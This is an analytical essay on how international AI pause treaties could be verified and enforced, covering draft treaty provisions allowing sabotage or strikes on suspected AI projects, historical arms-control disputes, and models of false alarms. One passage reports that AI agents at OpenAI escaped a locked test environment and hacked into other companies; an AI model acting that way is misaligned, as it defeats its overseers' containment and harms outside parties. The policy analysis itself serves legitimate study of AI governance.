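The Conditional AI Safety Treaty has a more careful procedure for judging models than for judging states. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that AI safety institutes examine every model above a compute threshold, at intervals the institutes approve. An institute has to be convinced that a model doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. If it decides that the risk is unacceptable, the parties must ensure that development pauses.

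This comes close to a standard of proof, and it seems to put the burden on the developer. An institute may also demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is below a stated level. Scholefield and colleagues mention, as a model for such levels, the American nuclear regulator's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor core below 1 in 10,000 per year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. The British institute has warned that current tests can't certify a system as safe.

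In their review of other proposals, Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement about the burden of proof. Luca Righetti thinks officials will need to see proof of danger before they stop a project, so he wants tests that leave little room for argument, such as a randomised trial of whether an AI model helps untrained people create a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety instead. An inconclusive test would allow the project to continue under Righetti's approach but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's.

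The treaty is weakest on how to get from identifying a dangerous model to dealing with a state that disobeys. Existential Risk Observatory's summary gives the network of institutes authority to pause development, but the detailed recommendations ultimately leave enforcement to each country. They suggest that an international institution could carry out inspections, partly to reduce suspicion between states. They include no procedure for finding a state in breach, no penalty for ignoring an order, and no instructions for cases where the facts remain unclear.

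Each institute may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on its own country's models, so institutes would have to accept each other's results. The United States would then have to trust a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official national institute, though five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

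Their review also includes a proposal by Robert Trager and others that would need no finding of guilt. An international organisation would certify countries that met its standards, and certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with the rest. A state that couldn't show its compliance would go without a certificate, so doubt would hurt the state that could resolve it. This should work well on a country that needs foreign markets, but it is harder to imagine the rest of the world cutting off AI trade with the United States or China because an auditor couldn't confirm compliance.

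### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

A treaty can survive for years without a ruling on a serious suspicion. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet missile defences. It allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a radar further inland could help guide defensive missiles. In mid-1983 an American satellite photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced across Soviet territory.

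Soviet officials said the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The Americans noticed that it looked very much like the Soviet Union's early-warning radars. They took the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission, which Roberts lists among the early specialised bodies for questions of compliance. The commission was made up of delegations from the two countries and had no judge or power to impose anything, so the two sides could only argue there in private.

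The United States therefore reached its own verdict. In January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation, and a year later his administration called it a violation without qualification. The Soviet Union responded by complaining about American radars in Greenland and Britain. Senator Malcolm Wallop said the wider debate about Soviet violations had got lost in technical and legal trivia. He thought the real issue was the state of America's forces after two decades of arms control, which is close to Iklé's question.

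In September 1987 the Soviet Union let three members of Congress visit the unfinished site. They doubted that the radar was meant to guide defensive missiles, but the administration didn't change its position. Construction stopped the following month. In 1988 the United States said it would not conclude a new treaty on strategic weapons until the radar was gone. In September 1989 the Soviet government agreed to dismantle it, and a month later Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar had violated the treaty.

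The dispute had lasted six years. The ABM Treaty remained in force until 2002, when the United States withdrew for other reasons.

The Americans were right that the radar was a violation, but those who feared it was part of a secret plan to defend the whole country against missiles were probably wrong. Later accounts suggest that Soviet planners chose the site largely because a legal one in the far north would have cost much more. The MIRI drafts would presume the worst in a similar case, since they treat any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build ASI. That presumption makes a finding easier to reach, but it could also cause an emergency over a bureaucratic shortcut.

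### Why an AI dispute would be harder to leave open

The Krasnoyarsk case is encouraging for the report draft, which also relies on two powers that monitor each other and have no judge above them. But the Americans could safely wait, for several reasons that might not apply to AI.

The most important difference was time. The radar was years from completion when the satellite found it, and the Soviet Union would have needed many defensive missiles before it mattered much. Even then, American nuclear forces would have remained a powerful deterrent. By contrast, 500,000 hidden H100s could finish a 10^27 FLOP training run in 47 days. If AI methods kept improving threefold each year, the computing power needed for a given result would also fall by a factor of more than 700 during a six-year dispute.

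The evidence was also unusually good, because the violation was the radar's position and direction, which anyone with a satellite could check. A data centre is visible too, but the violation would be in what its chips are doing. Waiting might not improve the evidence, because the operator could finish the run, delete the records and put the chips to legal use.

The United States also had something to offer, because the Soviet Union wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons and limits on Reagan's missile defence programme. Those aims gave the Soviet Union reasons to settle, and it got a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, in 1985. In an AI dispute, the worried government could delay chip sales or permitted training runs, but neither delay would matter much to a rival that expected to have ASI within the year.

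Finally, the Soviet Union could correct the violation visibly, and dismantling the radar settled the dispute. A country that admitted to an illegal training run could hand over the chips and let inspectors watch it delete the model, but it couldn't prove that it had kept no copy.

The comparison works better for a building still under construction. If a satellite spotted a suspicious data hall before its owner had installed the chips, other governments might have months or years to ask questions, demand a visit and bargain over what went inside. They would have far less time if the hall were already running when they found it.

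## Sabotage and military force on uncertain evidence

If the suspicious data hall is already running, its owner has kept inspectors out, and the council can't agree on a finding, both MIRI drafts leave the worried government one option. Under Article XII, it can take Protective Actions, which range from hacking the hall's computers to bombing it, without advance approval from any other country.

### What Article XII allows

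A party may act if it has credible evidence that someone is working towards ASI in breach of the treaty, or is about to. The target can be a company, a party to the treaty or a country that never joined. The evidence must point to a breach of the ban on ASI or of the rules on training, chip sites, chip production, chip use or research. This list omits the rules on challenge inspections, so refusing inspectors access to a suspected site isn't in itself a ground for force. But since the drafts don't define credible evidence, a government could treat the refusal as part of its evidence.

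Protective Actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Milder steps normally come first. The examples given are trade restrictions or sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. Oddly, they leave out inspections, which would do far more than a visa ban to settle a doubt about compliance. A government can skip the milder steps in an emergency or a "time-sensitive" situation, and it decides for itself whether it is in one. Ten thousand hidden H100s could exceed the drafts' training cap in 2.3 days, so almost any suspected training run would qualify.

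The permitted measures include cyberattacks, seizing chip clusters, military strikes on AI hardware, and disabling particular facilities. These could stop a large training run, but they would do little to stop twenty researchers with a new idea and a few chips. The attacker must limit harm to civilians where practical, and may not use the action as a pretext to take territory, extract resources or change the government.

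The attacker must also publish a statement that explains the attack's purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, and commits to stop under stated conditions. The statement doesn't have to include evidence. The attacker can also delay publication until "security permits", so it might never publish a statement about a secret cyberattack.

The action must end once the treaty's authorities certify that the dangerous activity has stopped, once the target has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant hardware, or once the attacker decides that the threat has passed. These conditions suit a guilty target better than an innocent one, which can't surrender a cluster it doesn't have. An innocent target would have to persuade inspectors or its attacker that the cluster never existed, possibly while under attack.

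Other parties, including the target, promise not to treat "measured" Protective Actions as provocations or respond with reprisals or sanctions. The council then reviews the action. If it finds the action unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can impose the same penalties as for any other violation. Neither draft sets a deadline for the review or mentions compensation.

In the book draft, a majority of the council could rule against an attacker. The report draft requires consensus, so the United States could veto a finding that it had bombed the wrong building in China. Before the attack, China could have vetoed an inspection of the building and a finding about what was inside, but it could not have vetoed the attack. The consensus rule therefore lets a suspected country block the milder responses but not the most dangerous one.

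The legal basis is also weak. Both drafts cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed of ASI may require pre-emptive action. But Article 51 refers to an armed attack that has occurred. Many lawyers would extend it to an imminent attack, but a training run is far from being one. Under Article 103, the Charter also prevails over any other treaty, so although the parties could agree not to complain about each other's strikes, they couldn't make an unlawful strike on a non-party lawful.

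### Why the drafters wrote it down

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the possibility of force implicit. They state it openly because they consider deterrence central to the agreement and think a clear threat deters better than a vague one. The threat has to deter even leaders who wrongly believe that ASI would benefit them. Stating it openly also let them add limits, such as the ban on regime change and the later review.

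The argument has merit, because a government that believed a rival was months from ASI would consider force whatever the treaty said, and it is better for the rival to know this in advance. But the text would also give a ready legal argument to a government that wanted to bomb its rival for other reasons. The limits only help if someone can enforce them, and under the report draft nobody could do so against the United States or China.

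Scher and colleagues cite these precedents: the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges around 2010; the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025; and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. These cases show that strong countries sometimes attack weaker ones over suspected weapons programmes, but the report draft needs a threat that works between the United States and China.

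### A ladder of sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that such a threat already exists, because governments will sabotage any rival's AI project that could dominate them or escape control. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), and they expect governments to take increasingly serious measures. The right-hand column of this table describes how each measure would affect a suspect that turned out to be innocent.

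| Rung | Example | If the suspect is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Agents or hackers learn what a project is doing | Little harm, unless the suspect catches them |
| Covert sabotage | An insider corrupts a model or its training data | A legitimate project fails or starts again |
| Overt cyberattack | Hackers disable a data centre's cooling or power | Customers lose service, and the victim can guess who did it |
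| Physical attack | Missiles hit the data centre | People may die, and the victim will want to respond |
| Broader hostilities | Threats or attacks against targets unrelated to AI | The two countries could go to war over a mistake |

Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They say they are describing how states will behave anyway, and they suggest ways to make that behaviour less dangerous. For example, they want governments to explain the escalation ladder to each other and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want governments to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so that they don't have to rely on spies alone.

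The strategy assumes that rivals can see enough to know when to act. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. They add that security at most AI companies is so lax that a capable intelligence service can get in. They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. They say that most projections give it months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time for sabotage.

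This is plausible for an open race between companies with enormous data centres, but less plausible during a halt, when a violator would be hiding a much smaller cluster and would take more care over security than technology companies do today.

### What the critics doubt

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, a co-author of the report draft, agrees that states won't stay passive but doubts that they could monitor the line they are supposed to defend. AI takes over research gradually, so a rival could keep making small advances without ever creating a clear moment to act. A model built to be good at programming will also be better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Abecassis also considers the demand for inspections circular, because a government would have to threaten sabotage over a line it can't monitor to get the access it needs to monitor it.

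AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, describes possible errors. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence. Or it might watch the chips and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's cheap R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Each government would also know that the other might attack out of fear, which gives both a reason to attack first. Spying wouldn't necessarily reduce tensions, since an agent checking on a rival's progress can also steal its methods.

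Even an attack on the right target may not achieve much. Abecassis notes that developers can restart a sabotaged training run from the last good copy, and that Stuxnet probably damaged only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In the war games he has observed, the two sides slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage, but not even physical strikes had yet halted AI development. A few games are weak evidence, though the result is consistent with how easily software can be copied.

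According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a country loses its ASI project whether it is deterred from building ASI or sabotaged by rivals, so it might as well try. This is close to Iklé's complaint that merely restoring the balance is a weak deterrent. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, by Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, questions whether either country could gain a decisive lead, since the two are probably only months apart.

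Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would produce most of these dangers with or without their plan. They accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they think that agreed ladders, talks and inspections would make such attacks rarer. They also think deterrence doesn't need exact red lines. American generals have hinted that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that limit lies. Sabotage could also be useful without stopping a project for good, because a government that had to protect its data centres would have less to spend on research.

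They add that a rival which hardened its project and rejected talks would confirm its hostile intentions. This is the weakest part of the reply, because a government with a legal data centre would also want to keep out spies, thieves and saboteurs. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if hardening made AI projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable.

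Some of these objections are weaker under a treaty. Abecassis recommends drawing the line earlier, at chip factories or large concentrations of chips, which outsiders can monitor more easily. The MIRI drafts do this and also control chip production, so a violator that lost 10,000 hidden chips to a strike might not be able to replace them for years, though it could still keep a copy of its model elsewhere. A government can't bomb a cluster it hasn't found, so none of this helps if it isn't sure whether the chips exist.

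By their September 2025 reply, Hendrycks and Khoja were presenting verification and enforcement as features of the more stable versions of MAIM, which brings it closer to a treaty. In 2026 other researchers looked for ways to make sabotage less tempting. Frelinger and Mueller, in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient, inspired by the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds mutual restraint and reassurance. These RAND proposals are in tension with MAIM, which needs each side's projects to stay vulnerable.

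*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could credibly promise not to crush its rivals if it got powerful AI first. It finds this hard when rivals are already convinced that the United States would crush them. If they are only uncertain, reassurance might keep their fears below the level at which they would start a war. Reassurance is useful in a halt too, because a suspected violator can often reduce doubts about its compliance more easily than its accuser can act on them.

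### What 30% suspicion justifies

In the earlier example, a single alarm produced a 30% suspicion of cheating. Seven out of ten attacks launched at that level of suspicion would hit a compliant party. Even after a second independent alarm, about one in four would.

A refusal to admit inspectors is weaker evidence of cheating than one might expect, because innocent parties may also refuse to protect military or commercial secrets. If 90% of cheaters and half of innocent parties would refuse, a refusal would raise the probability of cheating from 30% to 44%, so more than half of the attacks made in response to refusals would still hit innocent parties. If only 10% of innocent parties would refuse, the probability would rise to 79%. Refusal is therefore much stronger evidence under a treaty that gives innocent governments good reason to admit inspectors. Under the report draft, either power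 can lawfully veto an inspection, so a veto would be weak evidence of guilt, but it could leave the accuser with no option except force.

Whether to attack also depends on what the attack would prevent and what it might cause. Suppose that a hidden project, if it exists, has a one in ten chance of reaching ASI before milder measures could stop it, and that a strike has an even chance of stopping it. At 30% suspicion, the strike reduces the risk of ASI by

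0.3 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.015

or 1.5 percentage points. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* compares the danger of a single ASI, built by a country outside the treaty, to that of a mass thermonuclear exchange. If the two are equally bad, the strike makes sense only if it adds less than 1.5 points to the risk of such an exchange, and less still once one counts the people it would kill and the damage to the treaty. Someone who thinks ASI would be ten times worse, because nobody would survive it, could accept up to 15 points.

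These inputs are all invented, and real ones would be little better than guesses. But they show why people who agree about the evidence can disagree completely about a strike. "Credible evidence" covers only the first number in the calculation. A government also has to judge how close the project is, whether an attack would work, and how the target would respond.

The lower rungs of the ladder are easier to justify on weak evidence, because a mistake does less harm. Espionage can also reduce the doubt, since hackers who got into the suspicious hall's network might learn that it really was modelling the weather. The book draft lists cyber capabilities among national technical means, so parties may have promised to tolerate some hacking of this kind, provided it is consistent with international law. But the hall's owner can't easily tell a hacker reading its records from one preparing to destroy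 its machines.

### Iraq in 2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining chemical and biological weapons. It had no inspectors present and kept poor records, so it couldn't later prove how much it had destroyed. It also hid its past biological weapons programme from the United Nations until 1995, which gave other governments good reason to distrust its other claims.

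The American and British bombing of Iraq in December 1998, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, was supposed to punish Iraq for obstructing UN inspections. The inspectors left just before the bombing and didn't return for nearly four years.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. The inspectors went back that month and made more than 700 visits. They found no stockpiles and no sign of a revived nuclear programme, but they still couldn't account for weapons that Iraq might have kept, including bombs that could have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. On March 7, 2003, their chief, Hans Blix, told the council that the remaining work would take months. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

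Before the invasion of Iraq, American intelligence agencies told their leaders with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The American-led team that searched the country afterwards found some old munitions but no stockpiles, and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Much of the biological evidence came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Several reports that seem to confirm each other may have a common source, in which case the later reports add little evidence.

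Iraq also acted as if it were hiding weapons. Saddam Hussein wanted to satisfy the inspectors, but he seems to have wanted Iran to believe that he still had dangerous weapons. A government under an AI halt might have a similar reason to let its rivals think it could have a secret project when it had none.

Article XII would probably not have prevented the invasion of Iraq. The American and British governments thought their evidence was credible, and years of sanctions and Security Council resolutions had preceded the invasion. The ban on regime change would have ruled out the war they fought, but they could have started with air strikes. Those strikes would have had no clear stopping point, because Iraq had no weapons stockpile to surrender.

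The drafts address one cause of the problem. Under the book draft, a country may not destroy AI chips without the agency's oversight, and broken chips count as working until the agency certifies their destruction. A government that scrapped 10,000 chips would therefore have a certificate as evidence, which Iraq lacked. But this rule can't help with chips that disappeared before the treaty began.

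### Iran in 2025 and 2026

In Iran's case, a formal finding came first. On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. The board objected mainly to years of poor cooperation over nuclear material and activities at undeclared sites. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said days later that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. But Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade and enough for around ten bombs if enriched further.

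Israel attacked the next day. On June 22 the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and some at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on June 24.

The strikes did heavy damage. The Pentagon estimated in July that they had set the programme back by one to two years, though an early American intelligence assessment had suggested only months. Such a delay can be valuable, especially for a halt meant only to gain time.

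But the strikes also made it harder to find out what was left. In early July Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and the inspectors left the country. A deal in September to resume inspections soon broke down, after European governments triggered the return of UN sanctions. Inspectors got back into some undamaged sites, but not the three that the United States had bombed. By November the agency could no longer verify the stock of enriched uranium, which it had measured regularly before the war. Other governments had to guess how much had survived and where it was.

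The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, while that question was still open, in a much larger campaign. They killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day, and President Trump urged Iranians to take over their government. A ceasefire followed in April. A government that had agreed to Article XII because it bans regime change would notice how quickly a campaign against nuclear sites had grown into one against the country's leaders.

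Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is fair but not entirely reassuring, because inspectors lost track of uranium even though it is heavy, radioactive and hard to make. A trained model fits on a few hard drives, so nobody could be sure that an attack on a data centre had destroyed the last copy.

The Iranian case also gives governments a reason not to declare their sites. Natanz and Fordow were under inspection when they were bombed. An AI halt would require countries to gather their chips in a few known buildings, and the MAIM plan proposes that those buildings be remote and exposed. This makes monitoring much easier but gives a rival a list of targets. A government that expected an attack would be tempted to keep some chips elsewhere, which is the violation the other side already suspects.

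### Whether a nuclear power would hold back

Iran could hurt its attackers but couldn't threaten to destroy them. The United States and China, the countries most likely to be able to build ASI, can each make that threat.

A government that had been attacked would find the ban on reprisals hard to obey. If it had risked everything on a secret project, it is unlikely to start obeying the law when missiles hit. An innocent government would be angry and would know that the evidence was wrong. It could also argue that the ban did not apply, because the ban covers only actions based on credible evidence. Its generals might also fear that the attack on a data centre was the start of a larger one, especially if the two countries were already in a crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to turn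 into a war.

An attacker's assurance that its strike is limited may not prevent retaliation. On May 7, 2025, India attacked sites in Pakistan that it said terrorists were using, and called its action focused, measured and non-escalatory in a public statement much like the one Article XII requires. Pakistan, which denied any part in the terrorist attack that had prompted the strikes, did not accept that description and retaliated. The two nuclear powers exchanged missile and drone attacks until a ceasefire on May 10. Neither used nuclear weapons, so a strike on a nuclear power need not end in catastrophe.

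China says it would never use nuclear weapons first, and a conventional strike on one data centre probably wouldn't change that. But China could respond by attacking American data centres, satellites or power grids, and the United States could respond in the same way if China struck an American data centre. Either country would probably also stop cooperating with the other's inspectors, as Iran did with the IAEA's, and this could end the halt even if the fighting stopped quickly.

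Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke a reprisal than an open attack. The victim may think a failed training run was an accident, or may prefer not to admit that someone got into its systems. But a secret attack can't easily serve as a warning, and the victim may start again. Between nuclear powers, the measures a government could most safely use on uncertain evidence are therefore likely to cause only a short delay.

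## Pauses that last only while others are seen to pause

A government or company that can't resolve a doubt about whether others are pausing, punish a cheater or safely attack one can still end its own pause. It can do so the same day, without anyone's consent. Under a conditional pause, this is the expected response to an unresolved doubt. If the parties also require verification before they begin, the same doubt can prevent the pause from starting.

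### What the AI companies have offered

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on June 4, 2026, contains the most explicit corporate offer. The company expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This depends on verification systems that don't exist yet, which would have to show that other developers had stopped or slowed and that nobody was secretly using the slowdown to get ahead. Several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would also have to agree to stop under the same conditions.

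Anthropic says it won't pause first because a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab is in front. It thinks violations would be much harder to detect than with other technologies, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and that whoever carried on could take the lead. It adds that earlier verification regimes took decades to build, which is longer than AI developers have.

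Anthropic also writes that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its own offer specifies none of these. Each company would therefore decide for itself whether a rival's pause was verifiable enough, and a company that wanted to keep going could set a high standard. Anthropic's offer leaves the other developers free to carry on if nobody can check one developer's pause, whereas the MIRI drafts require that chips be switched off if nobody can check their use.

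Anthropic would need to verify the behaviour of Chinese labs, among others, and at least some Chinese observers doubt its motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its statement, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. It also describes the statement as a call for the world's major labs to slow down or pause, whereas Anthropic had written that the world should have the option to do so.

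In the Pacing the Frontier letter, published on July 28, AI company employees asked the US government to help build tools for slowing down. The letter had 1,134 signatories that day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and more than 1,200 by the next day (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). IFP, a Washington think tank, supports some preparation but objects that "pacing" is vague and could cover many different policies. A signatory who wanted a full halt and one who wanted slightly slower releases could both support the letter.

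According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on July 21 that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. That pause could be useful whatever competitors did, because it dealt with a danger inside the company. But a pause meant to slow the whole industry is a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab gains by speeding ahead whatever the others do, even though every lab might prefer that all slow down.

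In September the leaders of the largest labs said they wanted to slow down together. Amodei called for a global slowdown in an essay on September 12. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly agreed in social media posts. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman had also hinted at a pact between the companies in an interview with Oreskovic (*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026).

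Amodei wanted independent auditors to check the companies, which would at least provide somebody to judge compliance. But endorsing a slower pace leaves open how slow it should be and what a lab may do if it thinks another lab is cheating. Huamani and Chan (2026) note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depend on mutual collaboration and to some extent on government regulation. Competition, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition were all obstacles. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that executives from Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have also promised to "self-police", which is about the weakest form of verification a suspicious rival could be asked to accept.

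### How a pause fails when nobody cheats

Economists studied this problem in cartels. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled firms that agree to produce less to keep prices high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce. The price falls if a firm secretly overproduces, but also if demand is weak.

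The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the price drops below it, they all go back to competing for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. In the model's equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms know this but still have the price war, because if they always blamed low prices on demand, any firm could cheat without being punished.

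*Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (Wittman 1989) models treaties in which each side can cheat and must decide how to respond to unreliable evidence about the other. In a simple game of this kind, complete trust would undermine itself. If a government were sure that its rival never cheated, it would dismiss every alarm as false, and the rival could then cheat without consequences.

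Suppose a government responds only if an alarm makes cheating at least 50% likely. With the 80% detection probability and 10% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, an alarm meets that standard only if at least about 11% of rivals cheat. Halving the false-alarm rate lowers this threshold to about 6%. Fewer false alarms can therefore deter cheating even if inspectors catch no more cheaters, because governments have more reason to act on each alarm.

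False alarms weaken deterrence in another way when the penalty is the end of the pause. Let v be what a party gains from each quarter of mutual restraint, compared with racing, and let δ be the weight it gives to the next quarter relative to this one. The probability of detecting a cheat is d, and the false-alarm rate is f. If the first alarm ends the pause for good, the pause is worth

V = v ÷ (1 − δ(1 − f))

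A party that can gain g by cheating for one quarter will comply only if

g ≤ δ(d − f)V

With δ at 0.97, d at 80% and no false alarms, the pause could last if the gain from cheating, g, were no more than about 26 times v. A false-alarm rate of 10% lowers that limit to about five times v, because a party that expects a false alarm to end the pause soon has less to lose by cheating now. If cheating for one quarter could produce ASI that the cheater expected to control, g might be so large that no trigger rule would work.

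In Green and Porter's cartel model, firms can cut production again after a price war and be roughly where they started. An AI pause would be harder to restore. After three months of racing, the labs would have better models and new methods, and some might no longer want to stop. A plan for resuming the pause therefore has to cover whatever people built during the interruption. The parties could lock the new models away or accept a higher ceiling, but they would need to decide which before the first suspected violation.

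### One alarm or two

An illustrative example shows how much depends on the trigger. Two parties agree to pause, and one reviews the evidence about the other every quarter. The other complies fully, but each review has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the first alarm ends the pause, the chance that it lasts three years is

0.9^12 ≈ 0.28

or about 28%. If it takes two alarms in a row to end the pause, the chance rises to about 90%. The price is that a real cheat gains at least another quarter. In the table below, each review catches a continuing violation with a probability of 80%, and errors in different reviews are independent.

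| What ends the pause | Chance that a fully compliant pause lasts three years | Average time to catch a continuing cheat |
|---|---|---|
| The first alarm | 28% | 3.8 months |
| Alarms in two quarterly reviews in a row | 90% | 8.4 months |
| Alarms in two of any four quarterly reviews in a row | 79% | 7.5 months |
| An alarm that a separate check confirms two weeks later | 89% | 5.2 months |

The last rule looks much better than the others. It protects an innocent party almost as well as waiting for the next quarterly review and takes much less time. But the second check has to be quick and must not repeat the first one's mistakes. Inspectors might get such a check by directing a company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search its records for violations, as AI Frontiers suggests. This would work only for a company or government that had already let the inspectors in.

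If a rule requires two alarms in a row, a party could also exploit it by cheating every other quarter. Two alarms in a row would then require at least one false alarm, so the party could cheat in six of the twelve quarters and still have a 56% chance of keeping the pause going for three years. Counting alarms over any four reviews makes this much harder, but is somewhat worse for innocent parties.

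It is optimistic to assume that false alarms are independent. If a windowless hall looks suspicious in March because its owner won't explain the power line, it will probably still look suspicious in June. If half of all false alarms recur at the next review, the chance that the pause lasts three years under the two-in-a-row rule falls from 90% to 58%.

So far we have assumed that only one party reviews the other. If each reviews the other and either may leave at the first alarm, a fully compliant pause has only an 8% chance of lasting three years. If leaving requires two alarms in a row, the chance is about 82%. Adding more labs or governments with the right to leave lowers both figures. An industry pause among half a dozen companies that distrust each other would need either a very low false-alarm rate or a shared auditor, so that one rival's mistaken reading couldn't release everyone from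 the pause.

### Slowing down first and watching China

Anthropic's offer requires verification before the pause begins. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project would instead have the United States slow its own companies and adjust the limits according to what China does. They think the government could do this with little preparation.

The simplest proposal is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A more lasting rule might reserve 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the companies publish. Another would let companies use AI for AI research only if the models finished training at least nine months earlier. The most ambitious proposal would limit risk. Outside assessors might, for example, estimate whether a company's work carries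 less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe each month.

The United States could tighten its rules if China adopted similar ones and relax them if China accelerated. Lifland and colleagues put the American lead at about four to eight months. They estimate that China would still need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods.

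That year works as a grace period, though they don't call it one. It allows time for four quarterly reviews. If each review had an 80% chance of detecting a Chinese breakthrough project, the chance of two alarms in a row within the year would be about 90%. If each had a 50% chance, it would be 50%. A country with a lead has time to wait for a second alarm to confirm the first, but it uses up some of its lead while it waits. In a deal where both sides stopped, China would have no such margin because it is behind.

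The American slowdown also avoids a sudden choice between pausing and racing. If a satellite image were ambiguous, the government could relax a limit slightly, look again and tighten it later. But China might see the relaxation as the start of a race and respond. Lifland and colleagues recognise the same problem among companies. They think that risk assessments every company trusted could let them all slow down step by step, as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but that one company's defection could send everyone back to racing.

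They expect a slowdown by the United States alone to gain at most a year or so, while an international agreement might gain years or even decades but would need more reliable monitoring.

### Plan A's ceiling and its last resort

The same project's Plan A is an attempt at a deal that neither the United States nor China can safely break. Astral Codex Ten describes the plan's limit as a ceiling on AI capabilities that both countries raise at the same time and rate, rather than a fixed amount of training compute.

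In the scenario, AI development speeds up under the ceiling in the early 2030s and stops in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans. These AIs then work on safety and other problems inside guarded data centres, with network connections so slow that smuggling a model out over them would take decades. The two countries hand some powers to AI around 2040, once they are very certain they can trust it, and superintelligence follows only after that. Other countries would get access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but no real vote.

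The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, with auditors in the factories, and trace existing ones through customer records. Monitoring equipment in the data centres would show each side what the other was computing. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told Axios for *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* that the openness Plan A requires of AI companies would cover "everything but the model weights". A declared company would then find it hard to conceal a breakthrough. But *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that members of the AI Futures Project team had different intuitions about covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

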